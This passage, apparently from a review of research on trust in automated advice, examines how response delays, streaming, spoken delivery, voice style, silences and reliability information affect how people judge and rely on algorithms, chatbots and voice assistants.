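| Sign of effort | Trust stays the same or falls | Trust rises |
| Plain cost | Trust stays the same, reliance falls | Trust stays the same, reliance falls |

On easy tasks, the first two readings can both predict a loss of trust. To tell them apart, researchers need to use hard tasks or ask people how much effort they think the machine made.

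A slow aid can also delay people by more than the wait itself. *Impact of delayed response on Wearable Cognitive Assistance* (2020) describes an experiment with a system that guides people through a task one instruction at a time. When the system responded slowly, people reacted more slowly to each new instruction after it arrived, and they stayed slow for a while after the system sped up again.

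### Slow algorithms and slow colleagues

In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) tested the first two readings in seven studies with 1,928 people. In Study 1, 304 people imagined that they were university admissions officers predicting how well applicants would do. Some consulted a colleague, and the others consulted an algorithm called StatCast. They read that the prediction had come quickly for three of the six applicants, in phrases such as "immediately", and slowly for the other three, in phrases such as "after a long pause". Study 2 used sales forecasts, with 302 participants.

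In both studies, people thought slow predictions were more accurate than quick ones when they came from a colleague, but less accurate when they came from an algorithm.

The effects were small. Efendić and colleagues report them as Cohen's dz, the average difference between each person's ratings of slow and quick predictions (slow minus quick), divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For predictions made by a colleague, dz was 0.25 in Study 1 and 0.15 in Study 2. For those made by an algorithm, it was −0.11 and −0.14. The algorithm figures match a calculation that includes everyone in each study, even people who never rated the algorithm. The test results for those who did rate it imply about −0.17 and −0.20. Even at −0.20, if the differences follow a bell curve, about 58 people in 100 would rate the slow algorithm lower and 42 higher.

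Study 3 examined the reason with 486 participants. Among those asked about humans, 81% said that predicting sales was difficult, while 79% of those asked about algorithms said it was easy. The table shows how accurate participants thought the predictions were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Source of the prediction | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

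The question described the response as "delayed" or "quick", which may have encouraged people to take its speed into account. The effect for colleagues was several times larger than in the first two studies, but the effect for algorithms was about the same.

People thought that slow predictions had taken more effort, whether a colleague or an algorithm made them. They rated a colleague's prediction as more accurate when they thought more effort had gone into it, but the effort they attributed to an algorithm made no difference to their rating. This explains why slowness doesn't raise trust in an algorithm, but not why it lowers it. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a buggy program, but they didn't test this.

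In Studies 4a and 4b, the researchers varied difficulty by telling 200 people that some predictions were easy, because there were nine or ten useful pieces of information, and that others were very difficult, because there were only one or two. On difficult predictions, people thought slow answers were more accurate than quick ones. On easy predictions, they thought slow answers were less accurate in one study and made no distinction in the other. The pattern didn't differ detectably between colleagues and algorithms, as the effort reading predicts, but only about 50 people in each study judged the algorithm, too few to detect a modest difference.

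Contrary to the main result, people in a supplementary study judged slow predictions from an algorithm of average expertise to be more accurate than fast ones. The safest conclusion is that a described delay slightly lowers trust in an algorithm when people think its task is easy, and can raise trust otherwise.

### Repeated delays and real money

People often use the same aid for months, so even a small effect on trust could build up. In Study 5, 236 people rated 12 football predictions by a real algorithm. Half read that the algorithm had made every prediction quickly, and half read that it had made every one slowly. On the first prediction, the slow group's rating was 0.44 points lower on a seven-point scale. By the last, the gap had grown to 0.78 points, mostly because ratings of the slow algorithm kept falling, even though participants didn't find out whether any of the predictions were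 right.

Study 6 tested whether quick predictions raise trust in an algorithm or slow ones lower it. Participants rated how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and ask a colleague instead. The average was 3.90 out of 7 after a slow prediction and 3.48 after a quick one. A separate group of 50 people who knew nothing about the timing averaged 3.54, almost the same as after a quick prediction. Slow predictions therefore seem to have lowered trust, perhaps because people expect computers to be quick.

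In the last study, 200 people saw 12 football predictions with response times in seconds, about one to three for quick predictions and 11 to 13 for slow ones. They chose three predictions and earned five pence for each correct one. Quick predictions made up 63.5% of their choices. Americans, who knew less about the English league, chose quick predictions 67.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for British participants. People may depend more on speed when they have little other information.

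The researchers assigned response times at random, so choosing quick predictions didn't affect people's chances on average. Favoring speed does hurt their chances when they reject a good but slow prediction for a worse source, as people in Study 6 tended to do.

### Waiting as time to think

Efendić and colleagues told people about delays, but people who actually have to wait can use the time to think. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) gave people simple visual recognition tasks with advice from good or bad algorithms, and varied how fast the algorithm responded. When it responded more slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less.

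None of the three readings predicts this. People should have followed both kinds of algorithm less if they took slowness as a sign of poor ability, and more if they took it as a sign of effort. The interviews offer a better explanation. According to Park and colleagues, people often spent the wait thinking about the task, considering how they and the algorithm had each reached an estimate, and comparing the two. In Lee and See's terms, the delay improved the resolution of their reliance, meaning that they distinguished better algorithms from worse ones more clearly.

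The change was larger for good algorithms than for bad ones, possibly because waiting made people both a little more willing to follow any algorithm and better at telling good ones from bad. These effects would add up for a good algorithm and partly cancel for a bad one, leaving a small drop. The experiments don't establish that this happened, but if it did, both the effort reading and the interview account could be partly right.

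The benefit of waiting also depends on whether the person has something to examine in the meantime, as a doctor with a scan does. Someone waiting for a forecast of a football match they know little about can't do much useful thinking, however long the wait.

In another laboratory experiment, 116 students received advice from an AI system that responded either quickly or slowly, and they could earn money for their performance. Some tasks called for quick intuition and others for slow reasoning. On both kinds of task, students showed less algorithm aversion when the system responded slowly, the opposite of what Efendić and colleagues found for algorithms. Less aversion is an improvement only if the advice deserves more weight, so the students may not have made better use of it.

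### Two, nine or twenty seconds for a chatbot

Tan and colleagues tested delay with a chatbot. They had 240 people use GPT-4o for three writing or advice tasks, such as composing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend who wanted to change careers. Each person waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer. After that, the text appeared at the same pace for everyone.

Afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7, the group that waited two seconds rated the chatbot's answers as less thoughtful (5.76) than the groups that waited nine (6.09) or twenty seconds (6.11). It also rated them as less useful than the nine-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). People thought slightly less of the two-second chatbot's answers even though, by the classic thresholds, it should have been the most pleasant to use.

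People's average trust in the aid ranged from 5.80 to 6.19 across conditions, with no significant differences. With about 80 people per delay, the experiment could have missed a small effect. People can also think an answer is more thoughtful without thinking it is more likely to be true, so ratings of thoughtfulness are not a substitute for ratings of trust.

Tan and colleagues describe moderate waits as the most favourable and suggest that longer ones may backfire. The ratings support this only weakly, because those after nine and twenty seconds didn't differ significantly on any measure. The experiment gives stronger evidence that very short waits lead to worse ratings than it does for an ideal length.

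People also sent about as many prompts and copied about as much text whether they waited two seconds or twenty. However, they had to finish three tasks to get paid, which gave them a reason to put up with the delay.

People interpreted the delay differently in their comments. Of the 140 who said they had noticed it, about 45% said it had little or no effect on them, about 31% thought the chatbot was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem. One person who waited twenty seconds wrote that the wait "made me question if my internet cut off". So some people using the same chatbot took the delay as a sign of effort and others took it as a sign of poor ability, and the second interpretation was more common in the longest waits.

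### Work that people can see

People may interpret a wait more kindly if they can see what the machine is doing. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had 266 people search for flights on a simulated travel website. Some got results at once, and others got the same results after waiting between 10 and 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites the website was supposedly searching and the fares it had found.

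People who saw the work rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7, against 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. This is the *labour illusion*, in which visible work makes a service seem more valuable even if it doesn't change the result. Ratings tended to fall as the wait got longer, with or without the display.

In a second experiment, 118 people used two travel sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose.

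| Wait on the slower site | Chose it when they saw the work | Chose it when they saw only a progress bar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

Most people avoided the slower site when it showed only a progress bar, but chose it when it showed the work it was doing. Buell and Norton attribute this partly to reciprocity, meaning that people want to reward a company that seems to have worked hard for them. But they measured how much people valued the service, and someone can feel grateful to a travel site without believing that its fares are the cheapest.

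### The same words, shown at once or streamed

Chatbots usually make their work visible by *streaming* an answer, displaying it piece by piece as the model writes it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a natural experiment on streaming at compar:IA, a French government website. Visitors there put a question to two anonymous chatbots and can vote for the better answer.

From March 2026, the site stored answers to save money. When someone asked a question that a model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to show a stored answer or have the model write a new one. The designers meant stored answers to appear gradually too, but a software problem made them appear almost at once. The typical stored answer took 0.3 seconds and the typical new one 4.3 seconds.

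When visitors compared an instant answer with a streamed one and picked a winner, they chose the instant answer only 22% of the time. The instant answers might have been worse for some other reason, so Chen and colleagues compared votes on identical texts, which was possible because every stored answer had originally been streamed. The 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms won, on average, 57% of those votes when streamed and 29% when shown at once.

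Voters also gave reasons that concerned the quality of the text. When the identical text appeared at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. These labels were optional and voters chose them along with their vote, so some may have been justifying a preference they already had.

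Part of the penalty for instant answers came from the contrast with an answer still streaming on the other half of the screen. Visitors could also give individual answers a thumbs-up, which they did for 5.6% of answers when both were streamed. The rate for an instant answer was 3.0 percentage points lower beside a streamed answer and 1.4 points lower beside another instant one, so about half the penalty remained when neither answer was streamed.

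Chen and colleagues consider two explanations. Streaming may make people think more work went into the answer, as in the labour illusion, or it may simply be easier to read than a block of text that appears all at once. They can't tell from the data which is right, so they propose telling some readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. This should weaken the effect if people judge by effort, but not if streaming just makes the answer easier to read.

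The result applies most directly to short, repeated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", because only those had stored answers. Also, most visitors didn't vote. Across all the answers that could have been shown instantly or streamed, instant display lowered the share that received a vote by 1.5 percentage points.

### Slower streaming

Chen and colleagues tested whether more visible work earns more credit, using 324,029 conversations in which both answers were streamed. They used days when a model's provider was busy, which slowed its answers for reasons unrelated to what the visitor had asked. Comparing quick and slow answers directly would not have isolated the effect of delay, because long answers and hard questions also take more time.

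Slower answers were not detectably more likely to win a vote. The estimated effect of doubling the response time ranged from a 5.4 percentage point decrease in the chance of winning to a 1.4 point increase. This rules out a large benefit from taking longer, but not a modest penalty.

Slow replies made visitors less likely to continue. When the first exchange took twice as long, the share who asked a second question fell by about 1.3 percentage points, from roughly 23%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were close to a minute or longer. Chen and colleagues found a similar drop in 4.4 million replies from ordinary ChatGPT use, though most of it came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth.

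This is what we would expect if waiting were only an inconvenience. People would use the aid less, but their opinion of its answers would stay about the same. Votes between two answers can't measure the effect of a delay that slows both, so a website that ranks its chatbots by votes could miss that waiting was driving people away.

### Why the results differ

"Slow" means different things in these studies, so their results need not contradict each other. Efendić and colleagues described delays in words or numbers, so their participants could only draw conclusions from the descriptions, with no extra time to think and no display to watch. In the experiments where people actually waited, delay could help them reflect, make them impatient or change how they read the answer.

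Most of Efendić and colleagues' participants compared quick and slow predictions from the same source, and the descriptions made clear which was which. Tan and colleagues' participants each experienced a single delay, and only about two thirds of those who waited nine seconds reported noticing any delay. Without a comparison, people may not know whether nine seconds is slow for a chatbot.

The chatbot studies also changed different parts of the wait. Models write text in short pieces called tokens, one at a time. At the pace Tan and colleagues used, 25 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes 20 seconds to write. The reader has the whole answer after 22 seconds if the first word is delayed by two seconds, and after 40 if it is delayed by twenty, but the text appears at the same speed in both cases. The instant answers on compar:IA appeared all at once, while busy providers increased the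 total time to the last word. A pause before an answer could therefore make it seem more thoughtful even if slow writing doesn't.

The effect of a delay also depends on what people are waiting for. A predicted football result gives them nothing to read, and most people think predictions are easy for an algorithm. An essay gives them more to judge, and they might think it deserves some thought. But Tan and colleagues didn't ask participants how hard they thought the tasks were for a chatbot, so this explanation remains a guess. The compar:IA votes also show that people still take delivery into account when they have the text in front of them.

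Finally, delay can change ratings without changing behaviour, and vice versa. Tan and colleagues found that delay changed ratings but not the number of prompts. Chen and colleagues found that it changed whether people continued but had no detectable effect on how they voted. Paid participants had to finish their tasks, whereas visitors to a free website could leave at any time. Chen and colleagues also mention an experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues in which a chatbot's delay affected novices and experienced users differently. The effects may differ again in spoken conversation, where silence has its own social meaning.

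### Whether a delay carries any information

Judging an aid by its speed is sensible if right and wrong answers take different amounts of time. The rule is

odds of being right, given a slow answer = usual odds × (share of right answers that are slow / share of wrong answers that are slow)

Suppose an aid is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. The table shows three possible causes of delay, each of which makes 180 of the 900 right answers slow.

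| Cause of the delay | Wrong answers that are slow | Accuracy when slow | Accuracy when quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A busy server | 20 of 100 | 90% | 90% |
| Harder cases take longer | 60 of 100 | 75% | 95% |
| Extra work that prevents errors | 5 of 100 | 97% | 88% |

A person who sees only the delay can't tell which row applies. Suppose the server is busy, so the delay is unrelated to accuracy, and the aid's slow answers are 90% accurate. Someone who thinks the aid is slow because the cases are hard undertrusts it, believing these answers are only 75% accurate. If this person is right 80% of the time alone, they may keep their own answer on all 200 slow cases and get 160 right, instead of the 180 they would get by following the aid. Someone who thinks the same delay shows careful work will overtrust the aid, expecting 97% accuracy, and may stop checking its slow answers even though one in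 ten is wrong.

With current chatbots, more than one row can apply at once. Models that reason for longer before answering are often more accurate than faster ones, so a slow mode can be a good sign. But within one mode, difficult questions tend to produce longer answers, and the model is more likely to get those questions wrong. Network traffic and busy providers also add delays. On compar:IA, the instant answers were word-for-word copies of earlier ones, so their speed indicated only that the site had stored them.

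This makes it risky for designers to use delay to impress people. Tan and colleagues suggest that makers of writing tools might deliberately slow the tools' answers, but they warn that an artificial pause can mislead users into thinking the system is reasoning. NYU Tandon's article about the study, *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, raises the possibility that people will trust slower systems too much, but the study didn't find higher trust after longer waits. Chen and colleagues advise against adding delay for effect, since delay reduced follow-up questions on compar:IA and produced no detectable gain in votes.

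If designers add a pause to give people time to form their own judgement, they should judge it by whether people then catch more of the aid's errors. If the delay is only technical, they could say so, for example with a message that the server is busy. That would at least give people a reason not to treat the wait as evidence about the answer.

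## What changes when the advice is spoken

People waiting for a spoken answer hear silence, which in conversation can suggest reluctance or disagreement. Once the answer starts, they have to listen at the speaker's pace and can't skim or glance back at an earlier sentence, as they could with text. They also hear a tone of voice that may sound certain or hesitant.

### Heard answers and read answers

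In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz tested whether people judge the same answer differently when they hear it rather than read it. They ran their experiment twice, with 399 and then 398 people in Germany. Each person received six answers to questions such as how many bones the human body has or what to do on meeting a wolf. Three answers contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf. Some people read the answers as search-engine results, and others heard a smart speaker read out the same text. People rated each answer's credibility from 1 to 7. The table shows averages calculated from the researchers' statistical models.

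| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, read | 5.73 | 5.16 | 0.57 |
| First experiment, heard | 5.85 | 5.49 | 0.36 |
| Second experiment, read | 5.75 | 5.25 | 0.50 |
| Second experiment, heard | 5.86 | 5.55 | 0.31 |

Readers rated wrong answers only slightly lower than right ones, and the gap was more than a third smaller for listeners. In Lee and See's terms, the listeners' ratings had poorer resolution. Listeners also rated answers with no source about as highly as answers credited to a reputable one. Readers rated unsourced answers lower in the first experiment but not in the second, so it is unclear whether readers are more careful about sources than listeners.

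Utz offers two explanations. People treat a spoken answer like a remark in conversation, which they normally assume to be true. Speech is also harder to process than text, which readers can go back over to find inconsistencies. But the researchers told one group that the answers came from a smart speaker and the other that they came from a search engine, and people may expect different things from the two. The experiments also measured only credibility, and nobody had to act on an answer.

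Speech doesn't raise trust in every machine. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), people said they understood a robot's plan better and trusted the robot more when its feedback was visual rather than auditory. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (2026) reports that spoken explanations lead to better-calibrated trust than written ones, but this result comes from a simulation, not from people.

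Listeners can check spoken answers in other ways if they have a reason to. *Say It My Way* (2026) studied blind people who ask an AI system about images. For medication labels and medical reports, they preferred to confirm the answer with a sighted person or compare several AI tools. They checked less when reading ordinary text, and one participant trusted the text on packages because "the app would not invent information". IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a summary of Gaiser's doctoral thesis, reports that smart-speaker users rarely question the answers.

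### Confidence in the voice

The wording of written advice can make it sound more or less certain. Research summarised in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that hedges such as "might" lower trust and words such as "definitely" raise it, even when the answer is wrong. Speakers also convey certainty through timing, intonation, loudness and voice quality, as *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) notes.

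People often hesitate when they are unsure, so a hesitant tone can help listeners judge a human advisor's answer. But a program that reads every text aloud in the same style sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers, so listeners can't use its tone to judge its accuracy.

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested how a voice's style affects decisions. They had 81 people read descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses, listen to a recommendation and choose again. The recommendation agreed with the person's first choice on half of the trials. The voice was human-like on half of the trials and flat and mechanical on the other half.

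People changed their diagnosis on 45.7% of trials where the recommendation contradicted it and on 1.2% where it agreed. Contradiction also slowed them down. The researchers estimated that people took 4.7 seconds to decide after a contradicting recommendation and 2.6 seconds after an agreeing one, measured from when the recommendation finished playing.

The style of voice made no detectable difference to any of this, although people rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy. This could be another case of people trusting an advisor more without relying on it more. But the human-like voice included audible breaths and hesitations such as "ähm". Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirkland and colleagues in which such fillers affected how confident a speaker seemed, so sounding less certain may have offset any benefit of sounding warmer. The estimate for switching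 was also too imprecise to rule out a large difference between the voices.

Confidence rose by 0.96 points out of 7 after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. The researchers take this as a sign of confirmation bias, but a rational person can show a similar pattern. Suppose someone thinks diagnosis A is 60% likely and B and C 20% each, and the aid is right 80% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two options. If the aid recommends A, the chance of A rises to 92%. If it recommends B, the chance of A falls to 25% and that of B rises to 67%. The person should then switch to B and be slightly more confident in it than they were in A. Averaging their confidence in their final choices would hide how much the contradiction had changed their beliefs.

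This example doesn't explain why people who kept their first diagnosis when the aid contradicted it lost only 0.36 points of confidence. They may have given the aid little weight to begin with.

The experiment shows that spoken advice can change people's decisions, but it doesn't show whether they follow right advice more than wrong advice, because the researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct. They wrote the cases without medical training.

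### Where a voice assistant can fail

Spoken advice can be wrong even when the program that produces the answers works perfectly. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, divide a voice assistant's work into four stages:

- *Attention*: detecting that the user is speaking to it.
- *Perception*: capturing the user's words.
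- *Understanding*: working out what the user wants.
- *Response*: giving the answer or carrying out the action.

If each of the four stages works 97% of the time and failures are independent, the whole assistant works only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Users usually see only the result. One person in the researchers' collection of 199 failures asked for the temperature in Murrieta, California, and heard the temperature in Marietta, Georgia. Another asked for the product of 54, 39, 33 and 22 and heard the correct product of the first three numbers. In both cases the assistant repeated what it had heard, so an attentive listener could spot the mistake. An answer of only "65 degrees" would have given the listener little evidence of a mistake.

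To compare the effects of these failures, Baughan and colleagues asked 268 people to imagine 12 of them. After each one, people rated from 0 to 100 their confidence in the assistant's ability, benevolence (whether it was designed to satisfy users' commands) and integrity (whether it would avoid harming users).

| Stage that failed | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 49.9 | 56.0 | 67.7 |
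| Perception | 44.8 | 53.6 | 61.4 |
| Understanding | 50.2 | 57.9 | 65.0 |
| Response | 43.6 | 52.5 | 57.3 |

When the assistant failed to act or acted wrongly, users' confidence was lower on all three measures than after attention failures. But the average for attention combines very different failures. Confidence in ability was 57.9 when the assistant activated without being called and 41.2 when it didn't respond to a call. It was lowest, at 38.5, when the assistant kept listening after the user had finished, and highest, at 62.6, after ambiguous requests, such as when someone asked the age of the fighter Johnny Walker and heard when the whisky company was founded. In interviews, users tended to blame themselves for such failures.

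Confidence in ability was 44.0 after a wrong answer, slightly higher than after a missed call. Yet a wrong answer can mislead someone who doesn't notice it, whereas a missed call is obvious at once. One user heard that a restaurant was open until 1 am, drove there, and found that it had closed at 11:30 pm. The survey described every failure to the participants, so it can't show how much trust people lose in ordinary use, where they miss some errors. It also had no ratings from before the failures, so it compares failures with one another but doesn't measure a drop in trust.

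The researchers also interviewed 12 users. Several had stopped using the assistant for the task it failed at but still used it for others. One person whose assistant kept picking the wrong name went back to choosing contacts by hand for a while, then tried the assistant again. This kind of trust is somewhat specific to the task, so a failure with names doesn't stop people from asking for music.

Speaking to an assistant can also change the answer it gives. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which shares its title with the summary of Gaiser's thesis, tested AI models that accept audio. The models were more likely to follow a user's misleading suggestions when the instructions were spoken than when written. An experiment that compares live voice and text assistants may therefore be comparing assistants that differ in accuracy.

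### What a silence suggests

People usually leave about 200 milliseconds between turns in a conversation, according to *Human turn-taking development*, which also mentions a study of 24 languages with an average gap of 59 milliseconds. A much longer gap suggests a problem. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* reports that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more are associated with unwelcome responses, such as refusals. In one recorded phone call, a man asked whether someone would be in the office on Monday. After two seconds of silence, he answered "probably not" himself.

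What counts as a long gap depends on the speakers. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that about half of the silences in conversations in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, lasted more than 0.9 seconds. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* suggests that familiarity also matters, so people may become more tolerant of an assistant's pauses as they get used to it.

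Some voice systems can now respond almost as fast as people. *DuplexSLA* (2026) describes one that takes its turn after about 0.3 seconds. But faster systems aren't necessarily better advisors. In *Voice Agents* (2026), one system responded after 0.65 seconds and was right on 85.6% of 900 test cases. A *cascade*, which chains together separate programs for recognising speech, composing a reply and reading it aloud, took 2.77 seconds and was right 91.3% of the time. A user who took the longer pause as a sign of poor ability would prefer the less accurate system.

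Long delays can also cause errors. In *Exploring a GPT-based large language model for variable autonomy*, people gave spoken commands to simulated robots in virtual reality. One participant complained that by the time the robots responded, "I had already continued speaking". When both sides talk at once, the user may miss part of the reply and the system may mishear the next command.

### Fillers and waiting times

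In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) measured what people think of slow spoken replies. In virtual reality, 54 people talked with nine characters, such as a hotel receptionist and a museum guide. Each character took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to reply. During the wait, it stood silently, showed a loading icon with a sound, or used a natural *filler*, such as a thinking gesture with the words "Hmm, let's see...".

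When the characters used no fillers, people found them less competent and less engaging at a delay of 6.5 seconds than at 1.5, and were less willing to talk to them again. Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above four seconds degrade the experience, but they tested only three delays (1.5, 4 and 6.5 seconds), which is too few to locate the threshold that precisely. Apart from ratings of speed, the four-second characters did not differ significantly from the 1.5-second characters on any measure, and differed from the 6.5-second characters only on engagement.

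Natural fillers made the 4-second and 6.5-second waits seem shorter, but did not significantly improve ratings of competence or anything else. The loading icon and sound had no significant effect. Kühlem, Zhou and colleagues found something similar with 35 people in *Phase-Based Latency Mitigation in LLM-Driven VR Agents* (2026). Feedback during the wait made it seem shorter, while feedback given while the person was still speaking helped less and was partly distracting. Neither kind of feedback changed how people rated the virtual characters' social qualities.

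Fillers could still affect reliance in ways these experiments didn't measure. "Hmm, let's see" sounds like thinking or doubt, but Maslych and colleagues' software added it to cover a delay, regardless of how hard the question was. Listeners could therefore trust the answer too much or too little, depending on which they heard.

*Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2023) reports evidence that waiting reduces reliance. In the second experiment, students sat opposite a small robot and judged which emotion a face in a photograph expressed. The robot saw each photograph first and said aloud how long it would need, from 1 to 20 seconds. The student then chose whether to let the robot answer or answer alone.

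Longer waits lowered both trust (standardised β = −.26) and reliance (standardised β = −.39). Each extra 5.8 seconds of waiting (one standard deviation) went with a drop of 0.26 standard deviations in trust and 0.39 standard deviations in how often people chose the robot.

The figures come from only 17 students, and Maehigashi and Yamada averaged their data in four groups before fitting the model. Averaging removes individual variation, which can make an effect look stronger than it is for any one person. An earlier online version with 100 participants gave much larger coefficients, −.73 and −.72, but each of its averages covered about 15 people instead of about four, which could explain much of the difference.

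The experiment also measured delegation rather than advice taking. The students never heard the robot's answers or learned whether those answers were right. Some may have been unwilling to wait, but trust ratings also fell, so impatience can't be the whole explanation.

### Detecting distrust from the user's voice

A voice assistant might be able to detect a user's distrust if it changes how the user speaks. *Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2020) used recordings from *Trust-UBA* (2020), a collection of people asking voice assistants for help with factual questions. The researchers told each person that earlier users had rated one assistant 4.9 out of 5 and another 1.4. The first assistant then answered every question correctly, and the second made mistakes.

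A program could identify, with up to 76% accuracy, whether a person was talking to the reliable assistant or the less reliable one when it had a series of questions to work from, compared with 50% for guessing. It did little better than chance on single questions, and no better than chance on recordings people made at home. Among the people whose speech changed most, most spoke faster and at a higher pitch to the reliable assistant.

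Even 76% is probably optimistic, because Pepino and colleagues appear to have chosen the best speech features using the same recordings they used to measure accuracy. The program also needed recordings of each person with both assistants to adjust for their usual way of speaking, and a real product wouldn't have those for a new user. And it detected which assistant people were using, not how much they trusted it. Human listeners also struggled to hear trust. Agreement among psychologists who rated it from the recordings was extremely low, though above chance.

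### Which findings carry over

The table separates findings that researchers have tested with speech from those that rest on written advice or visual displays.

| Finding | Status for spoken advice |
|---|---|
| People often give up their own answer when an aid contradicts it, and decide more slowly | Tested by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues |
| People give wrong answers only slightly lower ratings than right ones | Tested by Gaiser and Utz, for credibility but not reliance |
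| People trust an unreliable aid less | Tested in *Trust-UBA*, together with a bad reputation |
| Long delays lower people's opinion of an aid | Tested by Maslych and colleagues |
| Long delays reduce reliance | Tested by Maehigashi and Yamada, for delegation only |
| People waste the most help from the best aids | Assumed from visual tasks |
| False alarms can make people distrust silence | Assumed from gauges and lights |
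| Without feedback, people may keep following a bad chatbot | Assumed from text chat |
| Waiting can help people tell good algorithms from bad ones | Assumed from visual tasks |

### An experiment on accuracy and delay

None of the speech experiments above varied accuracy and delay separately while measuring whether people followed right and wrong advice. Researchers could do this with prerecorded answers. Each participant would answer 40 two-option questions with help from one of six spoken aids, which would be right 60% or 90% of the time and reply after 0.5, 2 or 6 seconds. Aids with the same accuracy would play the same recordings, so they would make the same errors at every delay. A live model couldn't guarantee this, because hard questions can make it both slower and less accurate.

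Participants should press a button when they finish speaking, as they did in Maslych and colleagues' experiment. This marks exactly when the delay starts and prevents the aid from cutting people off. The main experiment should also leave out fillers, because fillers would appear only in the longer waits.

A six-second pause gives people more time to think as well as more silence. To separate these effects, another group could use the 0.5-second aid but wait 5.5 seconds before asking each question. This group should behave like people with the six-second aid if thinking time matters, but like people who use the 0.5-second aid without waiting if only the aid's silence matters.

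The researchers would need to record:

- the participant's first answer and confidence, before any advice
- the final answer and confidence
- the operator response time, measured both from the word that reveals the aid's answer and from the end of the recording, since listeners may decide before the aid stops talking
- trust ratings and estimates of the aid's error rate, after every ten questions.

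They should also tell a random half of the participants the correct answer after each question, as Jones and colleagues did in one of their text-chat experiments. This would show whether people can learn a spoken aid's accuracy without feedback.

Researchers can compare participants' first and final answers to distinguish a change in willingness to follow the aid from a change in ability to recognise its errors. The table shows two invented results for cases where the participant and the aid initially disagree.

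| | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick aid | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| Slow aid, if people follow all advice less | 55% | 25% | 0.80 |
| Slow aid, if people judge advice better | 75% | 25% | 1.35 |

Switching to wrong advice falls by the same amount in both results, so a study that recorded only wrong advice couldn't tell them apart.

The researchers would compare reliance on the 60% and 90% aids to test whether people calibrate to an aid's overall accuracy. Well-calibrated people should follow the better aid much more often. If a delay lowers reliance on both aids equally, it has made people more reluctant in general. If the difference in reliance shrinks, people have become worse at matching their reliance to the aid's accuracy. The trust ratings would show whether their attitudes changed in the same way.

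The 90% aid would make only four errors in 40 questions. Someone who answers 70% of questions correctly without help would have about three chances to resist its wrong advice, far too few to measure one person's behaviour. With 200 people per aid, there would be about 560 such chances for each version of the 90% aid, but the six main groups alone would need 1,200 participants. Adding more errors would reduce the number of participants needed, but people would no longer have good reason to trust the aid.

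## What brings reliance into line with accuracy

A remedy for poor reliance can help people tell right advice from wrong, or it can make them follow all advice less often, which helps only if the aid is poor. To tell these effects apart, we again need to compare how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

The simplest remedy is to tell people how often the aid is right, but some figures are much more useful than others. Schuler reanalysed an experiment by Du and colleagues in which 60 people did a tracking task while an aid looked for threats in drone images. People could check the images themselves, but this took time away from tracking. The researchers told one group the aid's overall reliability. They told another how often it detected a threat when there was one and how often it gave no alarm when there was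 none. A third group learned its predictive values, which are how often there was a threat when it gave an alarm and how often there was none when it didn't.

The table shows the second half of the session with the worse of two aids. That aid was right 54% of the time when it sounded an alarm and 92% of the time when it stayed silent.

| What people knew | Silences they checked | Total score |
|---|---|---|
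| Overall reliability | 49% | 265 |
| Hit rate and rate of silence in safe cases | 64% | 256 |
| Predictive values | 14% | 278 |

People who knew the predictive values left most silences unchecked and were about as accurate on those trials as the other groups. More than half of them still checked nearly every alarm. They had learned to treat a less reliable signal differently from a reliable one. A hit rate helps less with this because what an alarm or a silence means also depends on the base rate, which these participants had to estimate.

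Schuler then compared giving students an aid's predictive values, either as they were or as frequencies, with giving them no information. The aid was right 67% of the time when it raised an alarm and 75% of the time when it stayed silent. Among the 78 students, those who were informed adjusted slightly faster but scored no better. By the last quarter, all three groups accepted 55% to 57% of alarms without checking.

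The two results are compatible. Alarms and silences were almost equally accurate in the second experiment, so the figures gave students little reason to treat them differently. Students also found out after every trial whether they had been right, so the uninformed group could learn from experience how accurate they were. That group's data came from an earlier experiment, which is another reason to give little weight to small differences.

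### Graded warnings and confidence displays

Predictive values don't identify which alarms are false. A graded warning helps somewhat by separating strong alarms from borderline ones. For example, the ship's collision alarm described earlier could use its low and high thresholds together.

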